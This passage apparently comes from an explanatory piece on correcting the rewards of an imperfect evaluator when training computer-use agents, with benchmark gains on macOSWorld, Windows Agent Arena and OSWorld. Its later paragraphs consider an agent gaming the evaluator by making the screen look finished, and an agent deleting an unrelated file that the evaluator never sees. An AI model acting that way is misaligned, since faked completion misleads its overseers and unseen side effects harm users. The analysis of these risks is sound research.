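If the evaluator accepts 10% of failures (f⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successes (f⁻ = 0.2), an accepted attempt earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Successful attempts then earn 1 on average and failed ones 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. The formula works only if f⁺ and f⁻ add up to less than 1, so the evaluator must be more likely to accept a success than a failure.

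The researchers estimated the two error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks for this and labelled the outcomes correctly. The table shows the share of benchmark tasks the agent completed before training and after training with corrected rewards, using a separate model for each operating system:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training with corrected rewards |
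|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 43.2% |

The average gain was 12.6 percentage points. Corrected rewards beat the evaluator's raw verdicts by 5.1 points on average, so an imperfect evaluator was useful even without the correction.

The correction probably gained those 5.1 points by changing how training progressed, since it changes the size of the rewards and stops failed attempts from earning a positive reward on average. If the error rates are constant, the average raw reward is f⁺ + (1 − f⁺ − f⁻) times the agent's success rate, so apart from the effect of discounting, the policy that succeeds most often earns the most with or without the correction.

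Constant error rates are also much easier to handle than the corruption in Everitt and colleagues' examples, where an agent can seek out the states with inflated rewards. If a computer-use agent learned to make the screen look as if the task were finished, f⁺ would rise during training. If it rose to 0.5, a correction based on the old value of 0.1 would give failed attempts an average reward of 0.57 instead of 0. The researchers would notice this only if they kept checking the evaluator against correct labels as the agent changed.

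An evaluator that judges the final screen perfectly can still miss harm done along the way. If the agent completes the task but deletes an unrelated file, and the final screenshot doesn't show the deletion, the evaluator will correctly mark the task as complete. A person who watched the agent work and objected to the deletion would be in the same position as the teacher who saw the glass.
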